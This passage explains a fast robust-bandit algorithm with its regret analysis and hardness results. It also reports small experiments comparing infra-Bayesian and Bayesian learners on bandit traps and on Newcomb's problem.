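*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a fast learning algorithm for one kind of robust bandit. The arms form a ball, as do the outcomes, and the reward is a linear function of the arm and the outcome. Each hypothesis requires the expected outcome $m$ of arm $x$ to satisfy a set of linear equations, $Cm+Bx+d=0$, and does not otherwise restrict the distribution of outcomes.

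For every arm $x$ and every expected outcome $m$ that the true hypothesis allows, the vector $(1,x,m)$ lies in the same linear subspace, which the agent doesn't know. For example, if the expected numbers of trips to the beach and the cinema always sum to 0.8, these two coordinates sum to 0.8 times the first. Without noise, each new average outcome would either lie in the part of the subspace already known or reveal a new direction. Real averages are noisy, so the agent represents what it knows with an ellipsoid that is long in the directions it has seen and thin in all others.

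The simpler of their two algorithms starts with a small ellipsoid and works in blocks of $n$ rounds:

1. If some arm has no possible outcome inside the ellipsoid, the agent plays that arm for the whole block.
2. Otherwise, it finds the worst outcome inside the ellipsoid for each arm, and plays the arm whose worst outcome is best.
3. At the end of the block it averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it stretches the ellipsoid in that direction.

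The agent starts by assuming that very little can go wrong and adds each kind of trouble only when it meets it, so it never has to learn about directions that nature doesn't use.

To see why the regret is low, consider the blocks that change the ellipsoid separately from those that don't. Each change increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of changes grows only as the logarithm of $n$. Each of these blocks costs at most about $n$. In any other block the average outcome was one the agent had already allowed for, so it earned nearly what it expected. The shortfall from the true guaranteed value is at most about $1/\sqrt n$ per round, which comes from noise in the averages. The total regret is then roughly

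$$n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}$$

This is lowest, at order $T^{2/3}$, when $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, that gives blocks of 10,000 rounds and a regret of around 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The better algorithm allows outcomes outside the ellipsoid but penalizes them. It stops playing an arm as soon as the accumulated evidence against the ellipsoid is strong enough, without waiting for a block to end. This lowers the regret to order $\sqrt T$, or about 1,000 for a million rounds. Kosoy and Pathak proved the weaker bound mostly by themselves, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to $\sqrt T$.

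Choosing an arm is the difficult part of the computation, because the agent has to find the arm that maximises a minimum over outcomes. Duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, just as it turned the search for the worst distribution into a search for the best hedge in natural extension. This leaves a single maximisation with nine quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. A known algorithm solves problems with a fixed number of such constraints in polynomial time.

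Small changes to the problem remove this advantage. In the table below, a simplex is the set of points whose coordinates are non-negative and sum to 1, and a polytope is a more general shape with flat faces.

| Arms | Outcomes | Each hypothesis's constraints | Fast learning with low regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | Possible |
| Simplex | Ball | Linear | Possible, by treating each corner as an arm |
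| Polytope | Ball | Linear | NP-hard |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | May multiply arms by outcomes | NP-hard |

In the three hard cases, planning (finding the arm with the best guarantee) is NP-hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is still hard.

The hard case, where the outcomes form a simplex, is the more natural one for many agents, because the probabilities of finitely many separate outcomes, such as the eight trajectories of the museum's plan, form a simplex and not a ball. Eight outcomes cause no trouble, since the hardness results concern problems that can grow without limit, but an agent with a thirty-step plan would have about a billion corners to consider.

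### The first experiments

Regret theorems compare a learner with the worst that nature can do. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reports how a small infra-Bayesian learner behaves in particular problems. The program stores only the corners of an infradistribution. Updating never creates new corners, so the number stored doesn't grow as evidence comes in. Given a single a-measure, the learner behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent with the same prior, as it should.

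One experiment used the two arms described earlier, whose chances range from 0.3 to 0.7 for the first and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm and had a lower worst-case regret than Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of chances. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed chances would also have pulled the second arm.

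In another experiment, the agent faced a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10 and a predictor that was sometimes wrong. The agent took one box when the predictor was right more than 55% of the time and both boxes when it was less reliable, which is the best policy in each case. The agent had nothing to learn because it knew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy from the start.

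The main experiment tested learning with two arms. One gave a reward of 1 unit with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. The world could be safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm also sometimes lost the agent 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was which, but none to whether the world was safe, and planned for the worse of the two worlds. The Bayesian agents had an exact prior probability that the world was risky, which the researchers set either correctly or very wrongly.

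| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

Regret here means the expected shortfall from an agent that knows everything about the world, a stricter standard than maximin regret. The figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trap. One pull in a risky world then adds 9.6 units to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trap once there before avoiding it. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 units, and the agent pulled that arm in almost every round.

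An agent that was cautious about the trap did as well in the risky worlds as one with the right prior, but it missed nearly all the available gain in the safe ones. On the same reading of the figures, the arm with the higher reward is worth pulling only if the chance of a trap is below 4%, so a Bayesian who gave the two kinds of world equal probability would also have avoided the trap. The experiment shows that a confident wrong prior can be disastrous, but not that an agent needs a credal set to avoid the disaster.

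In all these problems, the agent faces the same situation every round, with only a few possible outcomes and a few hypotheses. The agent's reported regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the experiments don't yet demonstrate the theoretical $\sqrt T$ rates.
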